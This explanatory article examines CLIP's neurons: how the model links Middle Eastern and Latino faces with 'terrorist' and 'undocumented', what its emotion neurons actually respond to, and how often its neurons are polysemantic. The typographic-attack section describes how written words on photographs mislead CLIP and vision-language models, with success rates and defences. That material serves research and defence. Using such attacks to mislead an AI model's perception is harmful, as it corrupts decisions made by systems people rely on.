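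### Do CLIP's outputs show the same associations?

Later studies found both associations when they compared photographs with written words. *Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023) collected 250 Flickr pictures for each of 14 groups and had an OpenAI CLIP model match them with a list of positive and negative words. "Terrorist" was the best match for the pictures of Arabs and the second-best for the pictures of Islam, after "impoverished". "Undocumented" was the best match for the pictures of Mexicans, and "illegal" was also near the top.

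The list contained only flattering and unflattering words, so "mosque" and "market" could not appear among the matches. Some words also seem to score fairly well with any picture of people. "Undocumented" was among the 15 best matches for Americans too, although it scored 19.6 instead of 22.4. Comparisons between groups are more informative. Janghorbani and de Melo calculated how much more closely each group's pictures matched pleasant words than unpleasant ones, and divided the difference between two groups by the standard deviation across all their pictures. Pictures of Muslims scored 1.72 standard deviations lower than pictures of Christians, and pictures of Mexicans scored 1.13 lower than pictures of Americans. When pleasant and unpleasant pictures replaced the words, so that only the image encoder was involved, the differences were 1.61 and 1.20. The image encoder therefore contributes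 to the bias, although this test concerned unpleasantness in general, not terrorism or immigration.

Pictures from Flickr contain clothes, buildings and crowds as well as people, but Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used only photographs of faces in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, Middle Eastern faces matched "terrorist" 1.05 standard deviations more closely than other faces did. Latino faces matched "undocumented" 0.64 standard deviations more closely and "immigrant" 0.28 more closely. OpenAI's CLIP also associated "terrorist" with Middle Eastern men in particular.

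OpenCLIP's results for Middle Eastern faces complicate the label "terrorism/Islam". Of the religious words tested, "jewish" was the most characteristic of these faces, not "muslim", so their link to "terrorist" may depend on ethnicity or region and have little to do with religion. Gender matters too, since "terrorist" was also the crime-related word most characteristic of men.

The training data is a plausible source of the association. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label the people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, on which several open CLIP models were trained. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as expected from their share of the collection. The person pictured may be a victim or a police officer, though, and even human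 annotators often disagreed about who looked Middle Eastern. In the same study, how often words and genders appeared together predicted 60 to 70% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias, but the results for ethnicity were inconclusive because there were too few examples. OpenAI has not released its own training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the count for the model that contains the terrorism neuron.

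A similar pattern occurs in models that learn from text. Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, compared the sparse-autoencoder features active for sentences about five religions with those active for sentences about terrorism. Islam shared the most features with terrorism in all five language models, though sometimes narrowly. In one model, Islam shared 22 and the other religions 17 each. In another, Islam shared 12 and the others 10 or 11.

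All this makes it likely that CLIP models associate Middle Eastern people with terrorism and Latin Americans with illegal immigration. It doesn't show that a particular neuron causes these outputs, since a neuron that responds to both "Islam" and "Attack" might have little influence on how CLIP matches a face with a caption. The studies of CLIP's outputs also used models with a different architecture from RN50x4, so their results can't be traced to the neurons that Goh and colleagues described.

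Ablation could connect the two, and it has done so for gender. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, examined a CLIP model that often mistook female doctors for nurses. They ablated four of the model's 384 attention heads, which are larger components than neurons, by replacing each head's output with its average. This reduced their measure of gender bias across occupations by about 5% and slightly improved accuracy. Ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not have the same effect. The results for age bias were weaker and less consistent. They did not test region or religion, and nobody appears to have published an ablation of the terrorism or immigration neuron.

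## Do CLIP's emotion neurons detect emotions?

CLIP's emotion neurons respond to pictures related to an emotion, whether they show a face, a gesture, a written word or a whole scene. Their activity is not evidence of what anyone in the picture feels, and OpenAI's researchers did not claim it was. The researchers found dozens of these neurons and worked out how CLIP combines them to match pictures with less common emotion words, such as "jealous". The best-controlled tests of emotion neurons come from later studies of other networks.

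### Smiles, happiness and happy people

A small change of expression can alter what a photograph is about, so recognizing expressions helps a model match photographs with captions. CLIP's happy neuron responds to smiles and to pictures of words such as "joy". The shocked neuron responds to slang such as "OMG!" and "WTF", and to surprised faces even when they are mostly covered. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, emotion neurons respond to both faces and body language, in animals and people, and in drawings and photographs. Some respond to scenes that contain no expression. For example, a "creative" neuron responds to art studios. The team included it among the emotion neurons partly because some psychologists' charts of emotions list creativity.

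The label "happy" could mean that the neuron detects smiles, happiness as a theme, or people who are happy. The neuron responds to the word "joy", which a pure smile detector would ignore, so happiness as a theme describes it better. A few other neurons are closer to expression detectors. The "silly expression" neuron, for example, responds most to peace signs and to duckface, the exaggerated pout common in selfies.

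The researchers also used a program that altered text step by step to find the wording that CLIP matches most strongly with each neuron. It produced "love a smile like this !" for the happy neuron, "in a deep sleep" for the sleepy neuron, and a string of near-nonsense containing "sudden collapse crying" for the crying neuron. The team picked the published examples from a set of 28, so they illustrate the labels more than they test them. The examples also don't always support the chosen label, as both texts for the "evil" neuron contain the word "angry".

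In a later study, *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's output and labelled one of its features "smile", a more modest label than an emotion. The feature's top images show smiles, and its top captions include "man smiling to the camera" but also "all smiles : football player has signed a contract". The second caption is as much about good news as about a physical smile, so the feature may also respond to that theme.

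None of this evidence supports the claim that a neuron detects happy people. Goh and colleagues warn that the neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion, which need not match the mental state of anyone in the picture. A picture of a mug with "joy" printed on it, for example, has such a cue but shows nobody who could be happy.

A neuron that detected smiles perfectly would still not detect happiness, because people also smile out of politeness or embarrassment. Goh and colleagues cite *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues that challenges the common assumption that facial movements readily reveal what someone feels. The reviewers say in the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) that software might detect the movements but does not detect their psychological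 meaning. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* describes a later study of famous actors portraying emotions. The actors used a variety of expressions for the same emotion, and similar expressions did not reliably go with the same emotion. Actors are only pretending, but if one expression can stand for several emotions even in a deliberate performance, a neuron that responds to that expression can't distinguish between them.

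### The "mental illness" neuron

The team closely examined one neuron in this family, which they call the "mental illness" neuron. It does not represent a single emotion. Nick Cammarata sorted pictures for it by the same blind method he used for the Trump and Ghana neurons. Judging by his total for all three, he sorted roughly 450 pictures for this one.

The neuron's strongest activations all came from pictures connected with negative mental states. It responds to pictures of words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "lonely", treatment-related words such as "therapy" and "disorder", and insults such as "psycho". It responds more weakly to drugs, to faces that look sad or stressed, and to the names of negative emotions. Its most negative activations came from pictures of exercise, sport and music events, and its activations for holiday photographs and pictures with pets also tended to be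 negative.

"Mental illness" therefore fits the strongest activations, while "feeling bad" better describes the weak and medium ones. Goh and colleagues point out that people often use words like "depressed" for ordinary unhappiness, which may be why one neuron covers both. A sad face is not a sign of illness, and neither label would justify using the neuron to screen photographs for people who are unwell. The mixture of clinical terms and insults is also a problem, since a poster for a therapist and a poster for a film called *Psycho* could both activate the neuron.

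The negative activations suggest an opposite, something like "having a good time", but later parts of CLIP receive zero instead of the negative values, as with the Trump neuron.

### Bored = relaxed + grumpy

English has far more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. The researchers used short "emotion equations", such as bored = relaxed + grumpy, to explain how the model matches pictures with the remaining words.

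The calculation starts from the score that CLIP gives to a picture and a text. Goh and colleagues approximate it as

score = (x · Wt) ÷ (|x| × |t|)

where x is the list of activations in the penultimate layer of the image encoder, t is the vector from the text encoder, and W is a fixed table of numbers that connects the two. The top of the fraction is called bilinear because doubling either x or t doubles it. The real model has an extra step, in which it averages over the locations in the picture and gives some of them more weight than others. The approximation treats all locations as alike, which the researchers admit is "somewhat extreme".

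For a fixed text, Wt is a list of weights, one for each image neuron. Activity in a neuron raises the text's score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. As an invented example, suppose the weights for "bored" are 2 for the relaxed neuron, 3 for the grumpy neuron and −1 for the happy neuron. If a picture of a slumped teenager activates these neurons at 4, 2 and 0, the numerator is 8 + 6 − 0 = 14. If a picture of a grinning sunbather activates them at 4, 0 and 5, the numerator is 8 + 0 − 5 = 3.

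The researchers calculated such weights for each word on an emotion wheel, a chart of feelings used in psychology. They put each word into three phrases, including "i am feeling bored" and "Me feeling bored on my face". They then used sparse logistic regression to distinguish each word's lists of weights from those of the other words, using as few neurons as possible. Finally, they removed by hand any neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of neighbouring letters or words).

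| Emotion word | Neurons in its equation |
|---|---|
| bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| jealous | success + grumpy |
| intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| surprised | celebration + shock |
| powerful | includes lightning |
| let down | includes destruction |
| embarrassed | includes the years 2000 to 2012 |

It is easy to read too much into the equations. The regression picks neurons that set a word apart from the rest of the wheel, so a neuron that matters equally for "bored" and "tired" might appear in neither equation. Removing the bigram neurons makes the equations tidier, but it may hide how much CLIP relies on the spelling of an emotion word that appears in a picture.

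Because of the approximation, the team also ran a causal check. For every equation they published, they artificially raised the activation of the neuron with the largest role while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This is good evidence that the neuron contributes to the match. They did not test the other neurons in each equation, or the combination, and did not report effect sizes. They also don't say whether the scores for other words rose. Raising the relaxed neuron, for example, should presumably raise the score for "calm" at least as much as the score for "bored".

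The check also can't confirm a neuron's label. If the "grumpy" neuron responded to frowning for any reason, including concentration or bright sunlight, raising its activation would increase the score for "bored" in the same way.

The researchers also reduced the weights for all the emotion words to two factors. These roughly matched valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how stirred up a person is), which psychologists commonly use to arrange emotions. The match is weaker evidence about the image neurons than it seems, because the weights come from multiplying text vectors by W. A text encoder that had learned from captions which emotion words are similar could produce much of the pattern on its own.

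### Why does "confident" involve an overweight neuron?

Some of the equations contain neurons unrelated to feelings. The equation for "accepted" includes an LGBT neuron, which responds to things like Pride flags. The one for "confident" includes a neuron for overweight people, and the one for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture. Goh and colleagues call these links problematic. They suspect that CLIP is using spurious correlations to match captions about emotions.

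Unlike in the case of the white coat mistaken for a dentist, the overweight neuron may respond to exactly what its label names. CLIP then uses a person's size as evidence for a caption about confidence. Even thorough testing of the neuron's label on new pictures would not reveal this link. The blank-image check could confirm such a link, but only where the neuron was the main one in its equation.

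Captions are the most obvious possible cause. Pictures of larger people may often appear with text about body confidence, for example. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports similar correlations in a large public collection of captioned web pictures, with men over-represented among faces classified as angry or disgusted, and women among happy ones. The links with age and race were weaker. An "anger" neuron trained on such data could respond to a face partly because it is a man's, and testing the neuron on everyday photographs would not easily reveal the mistake.

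### Tests with controlled faces

With synthetic faces, researchers can change the smile and nothing else. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) ran CLIP on 18,000 synthetic faces based on 100 starting faces. They turned each starting face into a man and a woman of each of three races, then varied age, smile, lighting and pose separately. They measured how well each picture matched words for social traits, such as "friendly". Changing the smile altered the matches more than changing the age did.

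CLIP as a whole therefore responds to the expression itself, and not only to the sort of person who tends to smile in photographs. The experiment did not examine single neurons. Lighting could confound a test that does, because changing it affected the matches about as much as changing age did.

*Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) examined single units in a network trained to recognise 2,622 people. It tested them on photographs of 104 other people, each posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Of the 100,352 units in one layer (counting each location separately), 1,259 responded differently to different expressions but not to different people. That number is weak evidence by itself, because up to about 1,000 units could have passed the 1% statistical threshold by chance, and an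 untrained network had 644 such units.

The tests on new faces are more convincing. A classifier that used only the selected units identified the expression correctly in 68% of posed photographs from another collection, where guessing would give 17%. On everyday photographs its accuracy was 30%, compared with 23% for units from a network trained on objects and 22% for units from the untrained network. Turning the faces upside down reduced accuracy to close to guessing for all three networks. Simple features such as brightness and edges are still present in an upside-down face, so they can't explain much of the result.

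People asked to name the expressions in the same everyday photographs agreed with the official answers, which are also human judgements, only 47% of the time. So outside the laboratory there is no firm standard for testing even the label "detects an angry expression", before asking whether the person was angry.

Which faces activate a "happy" unit also depends on the training pictures. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* describes how networks trained on face collections from different countries responded when one facial movement was varied at a time. Raising the corners of the lips increased the "happy" unit's response regardless of the training collection. Stretching the mouth open lowered it slightly after training on one collection and much more after training on the other.

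### What happens when researchers switch emotion neurons off?

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, studied an image classifier trained only to name objects. They looked for neurons that responded most to pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures in two standard collections, then trained a new final layer to recognise those categories. They measured performance with a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Setting the "unpleasant" neurons of a layer to zero lowered the score for unpleasant pictures from 0.62 to as little as 0.13 in one collection, and from 0.67 to 0.41 in the other. Removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

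These neurons clearly matter for the task, but "unpleasant" describes how a picture makes viewers feel, not an emotion shown in it. A neuron that responds to snakes or wounds would pass the test. The pictures were greyscale, which at least rules out colour as the explanation.

In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three models that answer questions about pictures and sound in a similar way, using faces. For each of five categories (anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral), they chose the 0.5% of neurons that were active more often for that category than for any other. They switched these neurons off and tested each model on 300 new faces per category. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

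| Model | Before | Matching emotion, neurons off | Other emotions, neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 60.5 | 34.7 | 63.0 | 60.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 64.0 | 53.7 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.6 | 38.2 | 48.9 | 47.5 |

Making the chosen neurons 50% more active had the reverse effect. In Gemma, accuracy on the matching emotion rose to 76.9%, while accuracy on the others fell by 4.6 points. We would expect the same result if, for example, the anger neurons made the model more likely to answer "anger" for every face, so the experiment is clearer evidence that the neurons influence the answer than that they influence how the model processes the face. The neurons are in the part of the model that writes the answer, not in an image encoder like CLIP's.

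Neurons that Zhao and colleagues picked using recorded speech also affected answers about faces, and neurons picked using faces affected answers about speech. An angry voice and an angry face share no visible feature, so these neurons seem to represent anger as a theme. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, found a similar result for directions, which are patterns across a whole layer rather than single neurons. Directions taken from written stories changed how models interpreted faces about as effectively as directions taken from pictures. In one model, adding emotion directions taken from pictures changed the emotion it named for 47% of faces but the gender for only 2%, so the effect was fairly specific to emotion.

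In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to remove the emotion from pictures while keeping their content, so that they could separate the emotion from the scene around it. They compared each picture with its neutral version and distinguished neurons for situational cues in the middle layers from neurons for the emotion itself in later layers. The CLIP team had put both kinds of response under one label. Comparing the pictures this way depends on the generator changing only the emotion, which is hard to guarantee.

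Most of these interventions involved many neurons at once. *TinyEmo* (2024) reports that switching off one neuron at a time in a small emotion-recognition model hardly changed its accuracy. The paper concludes that other neurons compensate, though some of the neurons may never have mattered much. None of these studies tested the happy, shocked or crying neuron that Goh and colleagues described. If CLIP spreads its information about emotions in the same way, switching off one of them might show very little.

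## Do these neurons join pictures with written words?

CLIP's image encoder connects pictures with written words, and writing a well-chosen word on a photograph often changes how CLIP classifies it. OpenAI's researchers found some of these words by inspecting individual neurons, which is good evidence that those neurons respond both to a thing and to words for it. But nobody appears to have shown that the change in classification depends on those neurons.

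### Turning photographs into piggy banks

If the same neuron responds to rubbish bins and to the word "trash", writing "trash" on a photograph of a dog should make CLIP more likely to classify the photograph as a bin. Researchers call this a typographic attack. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed the attack after the team discovered that the model was using text to classify images. Chelsea Voss then tested it.

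The team first stuck handwritten labels on household objects, such as an apple. To measure the effect, they then used a program to write a word in the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7 to 8% of the pixels. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the image encoder's activations, assigned each photograph to an ImageNet category. Without the added text, it classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. The team counted an attack as successful if the probe ranked the target category first and the photograph had not already been in that category.

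| Text added | Target category | Success rate | How the team found the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | inspecting neurons |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | searching category names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | inspecting neurons |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% | inspecting neurons |

One neuron responds to piggy banks and to the text "price", "cheap" and "$". An automated search for short category names that worked as attacks found "shark", "pizza", "rifle" and "iPod". Only the attacks based on neurons test the neurons' labels, because for those the team used what a neuron responds to to predict which text would lead to which category. The success of "shark" shows that writing affects CLIP's classifications, but it isn't evidence about any particular neuron.

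The linear probe makes these results more convincing. CLIP normally classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a pizza", so the written word "pizza" might match the caption simply because the letters are the same. The probe used no captions and had learned its categories from photographs. The written word "trash" could therefore lead to the label "waste container" only by activating a feature that the probe had learned to associate with photographs of waste containers. That feature could still respond only to text if many of the bins in those photographs had "trash" printed on them.

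The success rates are not typical, since the team published attacks that worked and did not say how many neurons had suggested attacks that failed. They also did not report repeating the "$$$" attack with the piggy-bank neuron switched off. A failure in that test would be much stronger evidence that the attack works through that neuron.

### Spelling and meaning

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found evidence that CLIP can connect a written word with a picture by its meaning, such as "playground" with a photograph of a playground, and that it can also recognise the letters alone.

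One test of meaning matched pictures of written words with ordinary photographs using only CLIP's image encoder. The best-matching word was correct for 15.6% of photographs of places and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 0.3% and 0.1% for guessing. The image encoder does link written words with things, but fairly weakly, since CLIP's usual comparison with captions was correct 37% and 57% of the time.

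A test of spelling used meaningless random strings of three to eight letters. CLIP matched a picture of such a string to the correct text, out of 20,000 options, 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words.

They then tried to separate CLIP's information about written text from its information about objects. The version of CLIP they used describes each picture with a vector of 512 numbers. They trained one projection, a table of weights that converts this vector into a shorter one, to keep the first kind of information and discard the second, and another projection to do the opposite. A penalty during training kept the directions each projection used close to right angles to one another, so that it would not distort the original vector too much.

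The reading projection needed only 64 numbers. It matched 92% of pictures of real words with the right text, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 57% to 0.2%, which is close to guessing. The seeing projection lowered word matching from 76% to 1.4%, but lowered accuracy on photographs only to 50%. It also raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 new photographs of objects with misleading handwritten labels.

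So most of the information about which word is written can be removed from CLIP's output without removing most of the information about objects. This is compatible with neurons that respond to both objects and written words, because CLIP can represent a word's spelling and its meaning at the same time. Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond mainly to spelling, such as one for "-ing", and a "positivity" neuron that responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", which have little spelling in common. They also found that the words whose pictures CLIP represents most similarly to "xbox" include "Nintendo" and "Playstation", which are related in meaning, and "Box" and "Lightbox", which are similar in spelling.

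Not all the evidence supports shared meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues cite work by Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues, who used methods from cognitive science and concluded that CLIP does not share a representation of meaning between vision and language. Because the projections act on CLIP's final output, they can't show which neurons or other components process written words.

### A few attention heads carry most of the text

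In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for those components in versions of CLIP built as vision transformers. A vision transformer divides a picture into small patches and gradually collects information about the whole picture in a summary vector. Components called attention heads collect this information. Each head gives every patch a weight and copies more information from patches with higher weights.

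The researchers first trained simple classifiers to recognise the object and the written word from the summary vector at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers and increased sharply in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the picture went to that area. A few heads had very high scores. The researchers then switched off the heads' contributions to the summary vector one by one, starting with the highest-scoring head. They kept a head off only if this improved results on photographs with misleading words and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than one percentage point.

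The table shows the accuracy of five models on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. For comparison, the last column shows the results when a program found and blurred the text in the picture.

| Model | Heads switched off | No added words | Misleading words | Misleading words, heads off | Misleading words, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
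| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

In the smallest model, switching off eight heads worked almost as well as blurring the words. It also raised accuracy on Materzyńska's 180 photographs from 54% to 85%. But the model became much worse at reading. Its accuracy at choosing the right word from a short list for a picture of text fell from about 56% to 25%.

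The heads account for less of the lost accuracy in ViT-G, where switching them off recovered about 60% of it, compared with 90% for blurring. Either some of the text's influence there takes another route, or the search missed some heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) criticises this search method as increasingly noisy in deeper models.

Hufe and colleagues also adjusted the heads' attention directly. The more weight the heads gave to the patches of the picture, the more effect misleading words had. This is good causal evidence that the heads carry the text into CLIP's output, but it doesn't show whether they carry letters, meanings or both. A neuron for bins could still respond to "trash" after receiving the word from one of these heads.

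The finding also doesn't transfer directly to the neurons that OpenAI described. Those neurons are in RN50x4, a convolutional network whose only attention step is at the end, after the layer that contains them, so they must get their information about text in some other way.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that changing about 0.02% of a CLIP model's neurons reduced typographic attacks. These neurons produce unusually large activations, and the researchers moved those activations onto the text in a picture to hide that part of it. The neurons are not ones for bins or piggy banks, so the result is not evidence for the labels of such neurons.

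### Do newer models still make this mistake?

Many do, though some do so much less than the original CLIP. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with a note saying "taxi". Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. For comparison, they also covered the writing with the colour of the note.

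Across 99 CLIP-like models, the handwriting reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The accuracy of RN50x4, the model that contains the Spider-Man neuron, fell from 98.2% to 32.9%, so it chose the written word about twice as often as the object. In this test the model matches each picture to one of two captions, and one caption always names the written word. Matching the letters in the picture to those in the caption could therefore explain much of the drop, so the drop is weaker evidence of shared meaning than the attacks on the linear probe.

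Models of the same design scored between 68% and 92% on the photographs with handwriting, depending on which dataset they were trained on. A few models trained on a much smaller scale lost no accuracy, perhaps because they had never learned to recognise written words.

The researchers also tested models that answer questions about pictures. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, which uses one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, fell from 97.5% to 58.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99.3% to 91.1% and GPT-4o from 99.5% to 96.8%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved for question-answering models that use CLIP, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026) does the same for household robots that use it.

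Westerhoff and colleagues found that warning a question-answering model not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), an instruction to ignore text did help when it was given to the image encoder itself. These results suggest that the mistake often begins in the encoder. But giving LLaVA a more robust encoder did not clearly solve the problem, so the rest of the model seems to matter too.

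### Horse neurons in a model trained only on text

CLIP learned from pictures and captions together, but *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied a system whose two main parts had learned separately. GPT-J, a language model, had learned only from text, and BEIT, an image encoder, only from pictures. Only the single layer connecting them was trained on captioned pictures. It converted BEIT's output into input for GPT-J, which then wrote a caption.

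For each picture, the researchers identified the GPT-J neurons that contributed most to the first noun in the caption. They estimated a neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by how much a small change in that activation would affect the noun's score. They then used the neuron's output weights to find which words it makes more likely. One neuron that was active for horses in pictures made "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden" more likely. About half of the highest-scoring neurons mostly made word fragments or punctuation more likely.

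The neurons with readable lists were more active than randomly chosen neurons where the relevant object appeared. They also responded more to pictures of their own category than to other categories. Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28 layers.

In the ablation test, switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, reduced the probability of the original noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers hardly changed it. The drop is large partly because the researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that noun. The changes in whole captions are more informative. Removing the top 100 neurons for one picture changed its caption from "a man and his horse" to "the soldiers on the road", while removing 6,400 random neurons left it unchanged.

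GPT-J's neurons formed before the model received any pictures, yet they could still help turn image features into related words. This does not require training the two large networks together, although the connecting layer had to be trained on captioned pictures. The result comes from one system and concerns groups of neurons more than single ones.

A "multimodal" neuron in CLIP responds to a thing and to a picture of its written name. Schwettmann and colleagues use the term differently. They showed that neurons in GPT-J respond to image features and promote related words, but did not test whether the same neurons respond when those words appear in GPT-J's input.

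They also concluded that GPT-J itself translates from pictures to language, because the converted image features entering the model were no closer to relevant words than random vectors were. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It compared image features with the representations that a language model forms for words within whole sentences, whereas the earlier study used the model's fixed vectors for isolated words. Across 15 other systems, the newer method made an average of 68% of the image features interpretable, compared with 32% for the older one.

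Many image features were interpretable as soon as they entered the language model, even when they came from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. Krojer and colleagues did not test GPT-J or study how the features affect a model's answers. If the same is true of GPT-J, the connecting layer does much of the translation from images to language, and the horse neuron passes on a meaning already in its input.

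### Responding to words and pictures does not mean having one concept

The claim that some CLIP neurons are multimodal has held up fairly well. These neurons respond to pictures of things and to written words with related meanings, and researchers used those responses to predict which words would change a classification. No one has proven that any single neuron is responsible for a typographic attack.

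A neuron that joins pictures with written words may still respond to more than one concept. The piggy-bank neuron's responses to "price" and "cheap" suggest a broader theme of money. The waste-container neuron also responds to necklaces, which have no obvious connection with rubbish, yet "trash" was the most successful attack in the table.

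## How many CLIP neurons respond to more than one thing?

Nearly one CLIP neuron in five appears to respond to unrelated things, according to the only direct count. The true share is probably higher, because the count relied on inspection, which can easily miss a second subject. Later studies found mixed concepts in other CLIP models, but nobody appears to have repeated the count for RN50x4, the model that contains the Spider-Man and Trump neurons.

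### Fifty neurons judged by eye

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, OpenAI researchers examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable and nine (18%) polysemantic but partly interpretable. They could not yet interpret the other three (6%).

The team gives a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable share. The usual formula for a proportion reproduces it:

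0.76 ± 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 50) = 0.76 ± 0.12

The same formula gives a polysemantic share of 7% to 29%. The layer has 2,560 neurons in RN50x4, so about 190 to 730 of them would be polysemantic.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in classifying the neurons. The article does not explain how the team distinguished the categories or whether more than one person judged each neuron.

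A small sample of images can easily miss a second subject that a neuron responds to. Suppose that 10% of the pictures that strongly activate a neuron show a second, unrelated subject. The chance that fifteen of these pictures all show the first subject is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. If the second subject accounts for only 2% of the pictures, the chance is 74%. With 200 pictures, it falls to about 2%, but the larger sample doesn't help if the second subject activates the neuron too weakly to rank near the top. The Ghana neuron, for example, responds to flags at the top of its range and mostly to ethnicity in the middle.

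Feature visualisation can also fail when a neuron responds to two subjects, because the picture often shows only one of them or mixes both unreadably. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that steers the picture towards a chosen theme, such as faces. They collected images on the theme and trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from other images by the activity in CLIP's lower layers. They then optimised the picture to fit the theme as well as activate the neuron. This can reveal a neuron's response to faces even if the neuron responds more strongly to something else, but it only works for themes that somebody has thought to collect images for.

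The count could also be too high, because people may disagree about which things are unrelated. CLIP's yellow neuron responds to the colour and to pictures of the words "banana" and "lemon", which most people would accept as one theme. Other combinations are less clear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a concept a model uses may have no natural human description. A neuron that responds to such a concept could look polysemantic even though everything that activates it has something in common.

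According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), researchers have shown participants the images that activate a neuron most and least, then asked which of two new images also activates it strongly. This test is stricter than asking whether some pictures seem to belong together, because the answers can be wrong. It doesn't rule out polysemanticity, though, since participants could learn both things the neuron responds to from the examples.

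The 76% figure also lacks a comparison. People can find a theme in many sets of pictures, so it would help to know how many random combinations of neurons look interpretable. Goh and colleagues write that single neurons seemed more interpretable than random combinations, but give no numbers. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found no such difference in earlier vision models.

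### Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip

Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons respond to subjects that overlap superficially in one respect and otherwise have little in common. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. The overlap in these examples seems to be spelling. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined". In InceptionV1, one neuron responds to cat heads and cars, which have no such obvious link.

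The researchers offer three possible explanations. The neuron may be left over from early in training, when CLIP could not yet tell the two words apart. The words may still be hard to tell apart in some cases, such as when they are in very large letters. Or the overlap may make it easier to fit many concepts into few neurons, which is a version of the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting concepts share them.

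The team could not rule out coincidence either, because any two subjects have so many aspects that some are likely to overlap. There may also be more ordinary links. For example, an actor and a velociraptor could well appear on the same film poster.

If the first explanation is right, early in training the Philip neuron should respond mainly to the shared letters, and responses to photographs of Philadelphia should come later. Researchers could check this with copies of the model saved during training. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) records the words and images that most activate a "dog rose" feature at several stages of training, in a CLIP variant trained to use few features at a time. Nobody seems to have done this for a conjoined neuron.

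### What a neuron contributes to the output

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) labelled neurons by their effect on CLIP's output. They mainly studied ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Each of its layers contains attention heads, which fill the model's summary vector, and neurons, which process one patch of the picture at a time.

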